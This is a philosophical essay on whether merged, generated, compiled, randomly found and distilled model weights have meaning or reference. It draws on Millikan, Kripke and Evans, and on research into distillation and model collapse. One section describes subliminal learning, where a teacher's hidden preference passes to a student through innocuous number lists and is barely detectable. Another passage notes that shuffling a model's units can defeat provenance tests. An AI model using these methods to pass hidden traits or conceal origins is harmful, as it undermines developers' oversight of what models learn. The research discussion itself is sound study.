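Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularised a simple way to merge models in their 2022 paper *Model soups*. They fine-tuned the same starting model several times with different settings, then averaged the files weight by weight. If a weight was 0.8 in one file and 0.4 in another, it became 0.6. In the version that worked best, they added models to the average one at a time and kept each one only if accuracy on a separate set of images didn't fall. A large image model made this way correctly classified 90.94 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet,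 a record at the time.

Each weight in an averaged file depends on the corresponding weights of its parents, even though no training run produced the file itself. Millikan allows a family to descend from more than one original. If both parents have a state with the function of detecting dogs, and averaging preserves that state, it has the same function in the averaged file.

Merged weights are harder to interpret when the parent models have different histories. Suppose developers fine-tune one copy of a language model on contracts, where "consideration" means something given in return for a promise, and another on letters of thanks, where it means kindness. If they then average the two sets of weights, a single state in the merged model might respond to both uses. If that state leads to a bad answer about a contract, the history of the parent trained on contracts makes this an error, but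 the other parent's history doesn't clearly apply. Unlike a chance duplicate, which has no history to settle such a case, the merged model has two that conflict.

Descent from trained models isn't enough to give weights a function either. Shuffling a model's hidden units doesn't change how it behaves, but averaging the shuffled model with the original mixes unrelated weights and will probably produce a model that writes gibberish. Both source models had the same functions, but the average may preserve none of the arrangements of weights that performed them.

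Wortsman and colleagues kept the merged file because it classified images well in their check, which gives the file a small history of its own. Like any choice between whole files, this choice explains why the file is there better than it explains why the file has one particular state.

### Weights from another network

Fine-tuning can store its results in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is a LoRA. In 2025, Charakorn and colleagues introduced Text-to-LoRA, which produces a LoRA from a description of a task. As *LatentSkill* (2026) explains, a separate network (a hypernetwork) calculates all the adapter's weights in one pass, without fine-tuning on the new task.

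Later systems use other inputs. Doc-to-LoRA converts a document into an adapter, so the model can use the document without having it in the prompt. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does the same with written descriptions of skills. Its training leaves the main model frozen and adjusts the hypernetwork according to how well the generated adapters work. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor comments on an agent's work in words, and a hypernetwork turns the comments into changes to the agent's weights.

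Suppose a hypernetwork is given a notice that the Elm Street clinic opens at eight, and it produces an adapter that makes a model give that opening time when asked. Training never rewarded these adapter weights, but on Millikan's theory a new item can derive its function from the mechanism that made it, as a chameleon's new colour does. Training gave the hypernetwork the function of making adapters that fit the documents it is given, so this adapter has the function of making the model answer in line with the notice. If the model answers "ten", the adapter has failed. The adapter also depends on the notice in the right way, since a notice giving nine as the opening time would have produced different weights.

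So generated weights fit historical theories quite well. If the hypernetwork had arisen by chance, an identical adapter would have no function to derive from it. The adapter would still depend on the notice, but nothing in its history would make "ten" a failure.

How developers train the hypernetwork may affect which function it passes on. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes some systems that learn from collections of fine-tuned adapters. Their outputs seem to have the function of resembling those adapters. The paper's own system learns from how well the main model responds with the adapter in place, so its outputs have the function of improving the response. This system can also draw several different adapters at random for the same question. These adapters can still have functions, because training shaped the range the system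 draws from.

The newest work combines generating adapters with merging them. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted one adapter to serve for several documents. They found that generated adapters for different documents overlap much more than fine-tuned ones, which have almost nothing in common. Averaging the finished weights worked less well than combining the numbers the hypernetwork calculates just before its last step, then running that step to produce the adapter.

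Suppose the second document is a notice that the Oak Street clinic opens at ten, and with the merged adapter the model says that both clinics open at ten. The answer about Elm Street is a mistake if the merged adapter's function is still to fit each notice. It seems reasonable to say that this is its function, but the argument is weaker than for a single document, because the hypernetwork in this example learned to make adapters for one document at a time. However, the designers of the merging method intended the merged adapter to fit every document, and that intention can provide a standard for judging the answer to be a mistake.

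### Weights compiled from a program

Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, produces weights without any training examples, so any meaning they have must come from the designers' intentions. A person writes a short program in a language whose operations match what the layers of a language model can do. For example, the program might count how often each letter appears in a sequence. Tracr assigns each variable in the program its own place in the activations and calculates weights that carry out each step. The resulting network does what the program specifies. Researchers use such networks to test methods for interpreting models, because they already know what every part is for.

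If a state in a compiled network holds the number of times "e" has appeared, that is its function because someone designed it to do so, just as someone designed a fuel gauge to show the fuel level. The designer's intention can therefore replace training for the compiled network, but only if something else explains how the designer's own thoughts have content.

The difference affects what counts as an error. Suppose a programmer wants a network that checks whether brackets match but forgets to include square brackets in the program. Tracr compiles the program correctly, and the network accepts "()]" because the round brackets match and it ignores the stray square one. The network is wrong by the programmer's standard but not by the compiler's, since its weights do what the program specifies.

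In principle, someone could write a whole language model by hand. Typing 124 million weights at one per second would take almost four years without a break. If the typist read the numbers from a printout of a trained model, the result would be a copy. If the typist understood what every weight did and chose the same numbers for that reason, the file would get its functions from design. If the typist hit keys at random and happened to produce the same numbers, the file would be a chance duplicate. Historical theories would treat these three files differently, even though they are identical and were all typed by hand.

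### Weights found by guessing

Researchers have also found working weights by chance, using very small networks. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified all the training images correctly. In the main set-up, described in their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, a network with over 10,000 weights had to distinguish two kinds of image, with between 2 and 32 training examples. Such a network can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. But among networks that fitted the training images equally closely, those found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those trained in the usual way.

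Later experiments found a larger gap. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Peleg and Hein got worse results from guessing than from training in 2024, and that they attributed the earlier finding to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Guessing quickly becomes too slow as the number of images grows, so Pakman and colleagues used a method from physics to estimate how accurately a typical random network that fits the training images would classify new ones. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, they estimated that such a network would get 28.5 per cent of new images right, compared with 58.7 per cent for a trained one. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap also shrank with more training images in most of their other comparisons.

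Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random weights that fit the data can also work on new data, provided a much smaller network could explain the data. The large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so weights that capture the real pattern take up far more of the space of possible weights than weights that fit by accident. Their bound on the error is roughly the product of both networks' widths and depths, divided by the number of examples. If the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep and the large one is 100 wide and 10 deep, the product is 30,000, so the bound is informative only with many more than 30,000 examples. Nobody could feasibly find such weights by drawing them at random. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe the question as still open for wide and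 deep networks.

A network found by guessing is a better candidate for having content than the file that matched a hash, although both were generated at random and passed a test. The researchers kept the network because it classified images correctly, so classifying them can be its function. Garson and Papineau also require competition, and there is a little here, because the search stops at the first file that succeeds and later files are never tested. If the researchers' intentions count, they give the network the same function more directly.

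It's less clear that the function extends to images outside the test. With 16 training images of two kinds, coin flips would sort them all correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and a network could pass by luck too. But if most networks that pass also work on new images, the network's design and the test together explain that success, even though no training shaped any individual weight. This would partly meet Shea's requirement that a state's relation to the world not be an accident.

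Guessing weights at random is not a practical way to get a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would land close enough to those of Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights, to behave almost exactly like it. Their estimate was 1 in 10^360,000,000. Their method is more likely to underestimate such chances than overestimate them, but no plausible correction would make guessing feasible.

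### Testing where a file came from

Being able to read a file's past from its weights would be useful, since its content may depend on that past. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models began from separately drawn random weights. A model and its fine-tuned copy, for example, share a starting point.

Their tests use the fact that hidden units have no natural order. In two models with separate starting weights, the unit most similar to unit 1 of the first model could be anywhere in the matching layer of the second. In a fine-tuned copy, it is usually still unit 1. The tests pair up the most similar units, measure how far the pairing preserves the units' order, and calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models were independent.

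Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models of the same design, which gave 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated pairs. The tests detected all 69 related pairs, and the strongest tests gave them p-values too small for the computer to store as ordinary numbers. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion pieces of text. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so the expected number of false alarms at a threshold of 1 per cent is about 1.4.

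Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat these tests by shuffling its units, so Zhu and colleagues made another test. It matches one model's units to the other's twice, using a different set of activations from the same layer each time, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This test also separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones, although its p-values don't have the same mathematical guarantee. It also identified which layers of one model Meta had used to build a smaller one.

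A positive result shows that two models are related but not how. One may descend from the other, or both may descend from a third. A negative result doesn't rule out overlap in their histories, since Zhu and colleagues count models as independent if their starting weights were separate, even if they learned from the same text or one learned from the other's outputs. Those connections may matter on a historical theory. Other methods use different traces. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found patterns in models' writing that reflect their random seeds and the order of their training text.

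The chance duplicate would have all these traces. If someone compared it with the trained model, Zhu and colleagues' tests would give the smallest p-value they can, and that person would naturally but wrongly conclude that the files are related. The calculation would still be correct, because a tiny p-value means only that independent files would almost never match so well, and the duplicate is one of the rare exceptions.

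A better test of the file could not avoid this mistake, because the trained file and the duplicate have the same bits. A test that makes random choices would have the same chance of each result for both files. Learning more about the marks that training leaves would not help either, since the duplicate has all of them too.

Showing that a file's weights arose by chance would take extraordinarily strong evidence from outside the file. Suppose a log records that electrical noise filled a disk, and the contents match a trained model exactly. The chance of noise doing this is about one in 10 to the power 597 million. It is far more likely that the log is wrong and someone copied the model onto the disk. Even an engineer who watched the disk fill should suspect a trick or a faulty instrument before accepting the coincidence. If a chance duplicate did appear, it would still be reasonable to conclude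 that it was a copy.

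## What can a model trained on another model's output be about?

Developers can pass on what a model has learned without copying its weights, by training a second model (the student) on the output of the first (the teacher). The student has a real training history, so its states can have content even on a theory that makes content depend on history. But training rewarded the student for matching the teacher, so its states may be about the teacher's output rather than about the world. Much depends on whether anything else, such as a person or a program that checks answers, helped decide which outputs the student learned from.

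### Learning to match a teacher

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs, usually so that a small model can do the work of a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though Rich Caruana and collaborators had already compressed groups of models into single ones.

A network calculates a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities q:

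q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. If the teacher gives the answers probabilities p, the student's loss is:

L = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i

Suppose "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are the only possible ways to continue "The capital of Australia is", and T is 1.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
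| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Student before training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Student that matches the teacher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Student almost certain of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.40 |

Training raises the untrained student's score for "Canberra", lowers its score for "Sydney" and doesn't change its score for "Melbourne". The loss is lowest when the student gives exactly the teacher's probabilities. A student that puts almost all its probability on the right answer has a higher loss than an untrained one.

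Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature during distillation because a teacher's small probabilities contain information. For example, a network is far more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both mistakes are unlikely. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the Canberra example become about 52, 28 and 20 per cent, so the unlikely answers have more influence on the student. They also added a second, smaller term to the loss that rewards the correct answer. If this term had a tenth of the total weight, at a temperature of 1, the loss would be lowest when the student gave "Canberra" 73 per cent instead of 70.

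Many developers train the student on text the teacher wrote instead of on the teacher's probabilities. Each word in that text then counts as the right answer. If the teacher writes "Canberra" 70 per cent of the time, the student still minimises its average loss by giving "Canberra" a probability of 70 per cent.

### The world, human usage or the teacher?

On the selected-effects theory, a state's function depends on which of its past effects made it persist. Distillation keeps whatever brings a student model's output closer to its teacher's, so the student's states seem to have the function of tracking what the teacher would output. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* holds that an ordinary pre-trained model represents only which pieces of text occur together. By the same reasoning, a distilled student would represent only patterns in its teacher's output.

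When the teacher is wrong, whether the student's state is correct depends on what that state is about. Suppose the teacher, asked for Australia's capital, gives "Sydney" a probability of 90 per cent, and the student learns to do the same. The student's state is correct if it is about the teacher's output, and false if it is about Australia's capital.

However, the explanation of why the state persisted can go back further than the teacher. Suppose a railway clerk sets a station's clock by telephoning a second station, whose clerk set its clock by an observatory's. The first clerk only tries to match the second station's clock, but the first station's clock still shows the time of day, and it is wrong if the observatory's clock was wrong. Similarly, a teacher's preference for "Canberra" usually goes back, through what people wrote, to the capital itself. The comparison is imperfect because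 people build clocks to tell the time, and that intention helps settle what a clock shows. But developers also train students to answer questions about the world, and few care about the teacher's habits for their own sake.

Millikan's conditions for copying give some support to this view. The student reproduces the teacher's preference for "Canberra", since it would have preferred "Sydney" if the teacher had. So the student's answer belongs to a family of answers that goes back to people, who kept repeating it partly because it was true. The argument is weaker for the student's internal states, because the student doesn't copy the teacher's weights, may not even have the same number of layers, and may reach the same answers by different steps.

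One of Hinton and colleagues' experiments shows how indirect the connection can be. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then distilled it into a small one without using any images of 3s. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test. Most of its mistakes came from a low starting score for "3", and after the researchers raised it, the student recognised 996.

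The student has a state that responds to 3s, although it was never trained on a 3. The teacher was trained on thousands of them. If the student's state is about 3s, it is about them through the teacher's contact with them, roughly as most people's thoughts are about enriched uranium through other people's contact with it. If the state is only about the teacher's outputs, it is a coincidence that it also sorts real 3s so well. The first description seems better, but the selected-effects theory doesn't require it.

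Checking the teacher's outputs for truth makes the choice easier. Suppose a company asks the teacher 1,000 questions, discards 170 wrong answers and trains a student on the other 830. "Canberra" is in the training text partly because Canberra is Australia's capital. If the capital were elsewhere, the company would have discarded that answer, even if the teacher had still given it. The truth of the answers therefore helps explain the student's weights independently of the teacher. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports earlier findings that a checked subset of model-written data can be much more useful for training than unchecked data, and sometimes more useful than the full set written by people.

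The check covers only the questions the company asked, and an answer can pass even if the working behind it is wrong. If the teacher makes two mistakes that cancel out and gets 17 × 24 = 408, a check of the final answer keeps the faulty working too.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A student model can also acquire traits from a teacher that the teacher's text doesn't mention. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a model that it loved a certain animal or person, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. They removed improperly formatted outputs and trained a student, which began as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. They trained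 a control student on lists from a model with no such instructions.

The effect varied widely. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06 per cent of the time, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so about 78 per cent of the time. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. A simple program trained to tell a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

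Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same model. A fine-tuned teacher is the original model plus a small change to its weights. If the student also starts from the original model, training it on the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's, and it picks up some of the teacher's other traits. If the student starts from different weights, the same outputs could move it in an unrelated direction. In their experiments, traits did not pass between models with different starting weights.

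Later work found that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19 per cent did, and the median rise was 0.8 points. The gap was smaller in another family of models. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of printed numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

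Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal was in the teacher's choice of numbers. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, matching only how often the teacher had started a list with each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the other family.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training adapters instead of the whole model, and reports that it disappears when all the weights are trained. But Tang and colleagues found it in a model trained that way, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

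The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teacher models that preferred a particular animal paraphrase ordinary text. The student models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, sometimes even when the text expressed dislike of it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference through number lists, then used the student model to process prompts for an image generator, which drew the preferred animal more often.

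These experiments show that a model can transmit a preference through text that isn't about that preference. The list "285, 574, 384" isn't about owls under any convention, and no reader could tell from it that the teacher prefers them. Yet the student's preference depends on the teacher's, since a teacher that preferred tigers would have produced different numbers. If this kind of causal connection were enough for content, the numbers would be about owls, which seems wrong.

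The student was already a trained model, so its word "owl" had whatever reference its earlier training gave it. Training on the numbers changed only how often it prints the word. On the selected-effects theory, this new preference has no function, because training kept the weight changes that produced it only because they helped predict the numbers. The preference was a side effect, like the thumping sound a heart makes as it pumps. So a trait can pass from teacher to student by a reliable causal route without being what the student was selected for.

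If a chance duplicate of the teacher were told that it loved owls, it would produce the same numbers, and a student trained on them would end up with the same preference.

### Can a long chain or an error break the link?

Synthetic text, which is written by a model or a program, adds links to the chain behind a word. For example, a person writes about Canberra, a teacher model learns from that text and writes a new article, and a student model learns from the article. According to Koch, training lets a model inherit the reference of the words in its training text, so if the teacher's "Canberra" refers to the city, the student's can too.

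The number of links in the chain doesn't matter in itself. People have passed on the name "Aristotle" for more than two thousand years, and it still refers to the same man. Nothing in Kripke's account rules out a tenth or hundredth generation of models using it to refer to him too.

Errors are more troublesome, because they can change what a name refers to. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", and *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a slightly simplified version of it. "Madagascar" first named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe that it named an island. His book spread the name and the mistake, and European mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, reached a large island there and took it for the one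 on his map. *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) places the decisive change in the sixteenth century.

Nobody in this story intended to change the name's reference, so every link meets Kripke's condition. A simple causal theory therefore implies that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the mainland, which they plainly aren't.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Noonan explains in *The Problem of Reference Change* that Kripke suggested a community's settled habit of using the name for the island can override the older chain. On Evans's main-source theory, the name now refers to the island because the island is the source of almost all the information people associate with the name. Michaelson keeps the causal chain but allows it to begin by accident. On his view, whether a mistaken use of a name starts a new practice can depend on what people do afterwards, just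 as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on one recording became the first scat singing only because others took up the style.

Suppose a teacher model mixes up two small lakes. It has learned from people's texts that Lake Morrow has a dam and a drowned village, but it prints these facts under the name "Lake Arden". A student model learns the name "Lake Arden" only from 10,000 pages that this teacher wrote. On the simple causal theory, the student's "Lake Arden" refers to Lake Arden, so nearly everything it prints about the lake is false. Evans's theory implies that the name refers to Lake Morrow, which would make nearly all of those statements true.

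To apply Evans's theory, we need to know which source is dominant. Noonan points out that Evans settles this by asking how the users of a name would react if they learned the facts. We could tell the student about the mix-up and see whether it then prints that Lake Arden has no dam. But its reply would depend on how people and models in its training text respond to corrections, so I doubt the reply would reveal much about the student's own use of the name.

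Michaelson's and Kripke's answers depend on what happens outside the model. If hikers follow the student's directions, arrive at the dam and start calling the place Lake Arden, the name will have a new bearer, as "Madagascar" did. If nobody goes there, the teacher has only made a mistake.

So an error can change what a name refers to without leaving it empty. A name is empty only if the chain of uses behind it doesn't start with anything real. Suppose a teacher model generates text about a poet who never existed, and student models are trained on a million synthetic pages about her. Every use of her name traces back to the teacher's output, and no amount of repetition will make it refer to a real person.

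### Three ways to check synthetic text

Developers rarely train on everything a teacher prints, and what the student's states can be about depends on how they choose.

People who check the text have their own connections to the things it mentions. A reviewer who reads that Canberra has cold winters compares the sentence with what they know about the city. Their approval gives the student a second connection to Canberra that doesn't go through the teacher. It also passes on any errors reviewers make, so the student's state might be about the reviewers' beliefs rather than about Canberra, as with fine-tuning on people's ratings.

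Checking code by running it avoids this problem, because nobody's opinion affects the result. The states that training keeps then plausibly have functions concerning what code does, but only in the cases the tests cover. If the tests for a sorting routine never include an empty list, training doesn't select for handling one.

Proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal proof, are stricter but narrower. Suppose someone defines "prime" in a way that accidentally includes 1, and a model proves a theorem about primes. The checker will accept the proof if every step follows, because it compares the steps with the definitions and not with what mathematicians mean by "prime". So a check of this kind can guarantee that a proof is valid without connecting its words to anyone's use of them. (Numbers don't cause anything, so a causal chain couldn't lead to them in any case.)

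Self-play removes human examples altogether. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, began with random weights and learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. On a function-based theory, this training is enough for the program's internal states to be about the board. Training kept the states that helped it win, and they helped by tracking the board, so a state can be wrong about where a bishop is.

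Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, applies self-play to language models. One model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. In some tasks, the model is given a program and an input and has to work out the output. In others, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. People supply no tasks or solutions for this stage of training. But the model has learned from a great deal of human text before self-play begins, so its words already have the usual history. Self-play can give it new states about what code does, but the method doesn't show that a language model can acquire English words without learning from people.

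R-Zero, a method that Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in the same year, has one copy of a model write mathematics problems for another to solve. It treats the solver's most common answer to each problem as correct, without an outside check. If the solver gets a problem wrong in the same way seven times out of ten, training strengthens the wrong answer. Both methods avoid human examples, but only Absolute Zero's training selects directly for correct answers.

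Two networks that began with random weights and exchanged signals only with each other would be a purer case. Suppose they get a reward whenever one prints a signal and the other picks the right coloured block. If "zup" comes to make the second network pick red blocks, on Millikan's theory it can mean that the block is red, as a beaver's tail slap means danger. But "zup" has no link to the English word "red". Even if one of the networks happened to print "red" as its signal for blue blocks, it would be using a separate word with the same spelling, so it wouldn't be misusing the English one.

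### What model collapse shows

Synthetic text can also lose information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. They called the result model collapse. Rare things disappear first, and later models produce a narrower range of text that resembles the original less and less.

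Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose a word makes up one in 30,000 of the words a model produces, and the next model learns from a sample of 30,000 words. There is about a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. If it is missing and each model learns only from the previous one's output, it never comes back. Shumailov and colleagues showed that in the simplest case, if this continues for long enough with samples of a fixed size, only one value remains, and each value's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

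"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which each generation of OPT-125m, a small language model, was fine-tuned on text from the one before. When later generations got none of the original data, perplexity on human text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also got a random tenth of the original data, the decline in performance was minor.

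Later studies found that collapse is neither quick nor inevitable in many settings. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculated that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the word's frequency in the original text. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that collapse is avoidable under standard assumptions if developers keep adding synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it, even as the human share of the data shrinks towards zero. It also constructed cases in which those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simple theoretical model in which generations that learn from each other's output settle on well-structured data rather than degenerating.

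Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare words in very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. Trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then only on their own output, the models kept 20 per cent of the rare words after 12 generations. They kept 49 per cent with 10 per cent fresh human text in each generation, and 86 per cent with half fresh text. They lost none when all past data was kept. Filtering for plausible text, by favouring sentences typical of Darwin, left only 2 per cent of the rare words, compared with 20 per cent for a filter that kept a random half. Filtering for plausibility removes unusual sentences, which a filter for truth might keep.

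These results show a loss of information, but they don't directly show that words stop referring. A line of models that loses the name of a small Australian town can't refer to the town by that name. But the name hasn't come to mean something else, just as a great-grandmother's name doesn't change its meaning when her family forgets it.

One of Le's last-generation models printed "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." The word "hybrids" came from Darwin through a dozen copies, so by Lederman and Mahowald's standard it can still refer to hybrids. The sentence means nothing, because the process that arranged its words no longer preserved an intelligible order. Collapse can therefore destroy the meaning of sentences before it affects what their words refer to.

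Le also studied what is lost when the copies are accurate but the world has changed. In an invented world of 2,000 facts, some of which changed with each generation, models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. Outdated answers show that reference has survived. If Australia moved its capital and a student model still answered "Canberra", the answer would be false only because "Canberra" still referred to the old capital.

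Le argues that somebody must keep finding things out, because if people only ask models and models only learn from each other, their information will become outdated. In Evans's terms, a naming practice with no producers left gets no new information, though the name can still have a referent, as "Aristotle" does.

### The student of a chance duplicate

Suppose a company finds the chance duplicate on an old disk, mistakes it for an ordinary model and has it write ten million pages without giving it any topics. The company then trains a student model on these pages, starting from random weights. Another company does the same with the trained model. If both companies use the same random seeds and training set-up, the two sets of pages will match letter for letter, and the two students will end up with identical weights.

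Unlike the duplicate, its student has a training history. A training program changed its weights billions of times and kept the changes that improved its predictions. But the student's use of the word "Canberra" traces back through the pages the duplicate wrote to the electrical noise that produced the duplicate.

On a causal theory of reference, the duplicate's student therefore inherits no reference. Training meets Koch's condition, because it ensures that the student uses "Canberra" as its training text does. But if the duplicate's "Canberra" doesn't refer, the duplicate has no reference to pass on. At best, the student's word has the same weak link through the tokenizer's table as the duplicate's.

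Evans's theory leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. Evans thought it absurd that a name could refer to something with no causal connection to its users just because it fits what they say. He compared this to seeing, where a person doesn't see an object that had no part in causing their experience, even if it looks exactly like what they seem to see. The city fits everything the student associates with "Canberra", including the cold winters and the artificial lake, but it had no part in causing the duplicate's pages.

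On the older view that Kripke attacked, the student model's "Canberra" refers to Canberra because Canberra best fits the descriptions associated with the name. But many of those descriptions contain names too, as "the capital of Australia" contains "Australia", so the whole network of words has to be matched with the world at once.

People could also give the words a reference later. Suppose the pages describe an uninhabited island under a name that nobody else has used, and sailors find an island that matches the description and start using the name for it. On Michaelson's view, this could begin a new naming practice, with the pages playing roughly the same role for the sailors as Polo's book did for Dias.

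The verdict changes if the company chose the topics for the duplicate's pages. If an employee typed "Write a page about Canberra", the name on the page came from the prompt, and the employee's use of it traces back to the city. The student can then inherit the name, although all the information on the page is still a product of luck. On a simple causal theory, the student's sentences would be about Canberra and true by accident. On Evans's theory, they still wouldn't be about Canberra, because the city isn't the source of the information in them.

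On function-based theories, the student's states have functions that the duplicate's states lack, because the student's states persisted by helping to predict the pages. They can therefore also fail to perform those functions. If the functions concern only which words occur together, as *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* maintains for pre-trained models, then the duplicate's student has the same kind of content as the trained model's student. Both represent patterns in ten million pages and can get those patterns wrong.

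If a trained model's states can be about the world, the two students differ, because only the trained model's pages carry the information about Canberra that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. The duplicate's student has states whose function is to predict text about Canberra, but none whose function is to track Canberra itself. Shea's theory implies the same, since it requires that a state's fit with the world not be an accident, and the student's states fit the world only because the duplicate's happened to.

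On the same theory, the student can still have content that its teacher lacked. Suppose the duplicate of the Othello model generates a million games, and a student learns to predict the moves. The duplicate's E4 pattern has no function, because nothing selected it. If the student develops a similar pattern, training will have kept it because tracking that square helped predict the next move. Each list of moves determines a board position, so the student's pattern tracks a real fact about each game, and it misrepresents the position when it gets E4 wrong.

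Theories that don't depend on history treat both students the same. An interpretationist attributes the same beliefs to both. On a conceptual-role theory, "Canberra" has the same inferential meaning in both students because it is related to other words in the same way. If reference depends on the designers' intentions, "Canberra" refers to the city in both students, since both companies meant to build a model that writes English.

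Checking the pages for truth would supply much of what the accident left out. Suppose the company has people compare the duplicate's statements with reliable sources and delete the false ones before training. The statement that Canberra is the capital is then in the training text because reviewers found it true. If the capital were elsewhere, they would have deleted the statement, and the student would not have learned it. The duplicate still wrote every word by luck, but it is no longer luck that the student learned from these words. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the student's states can then begin to be about Canberra. The reviewers also read "Canberra" as the city's name when they approved the page, so a causal theorist could say that the word the student learned was partly theirs.
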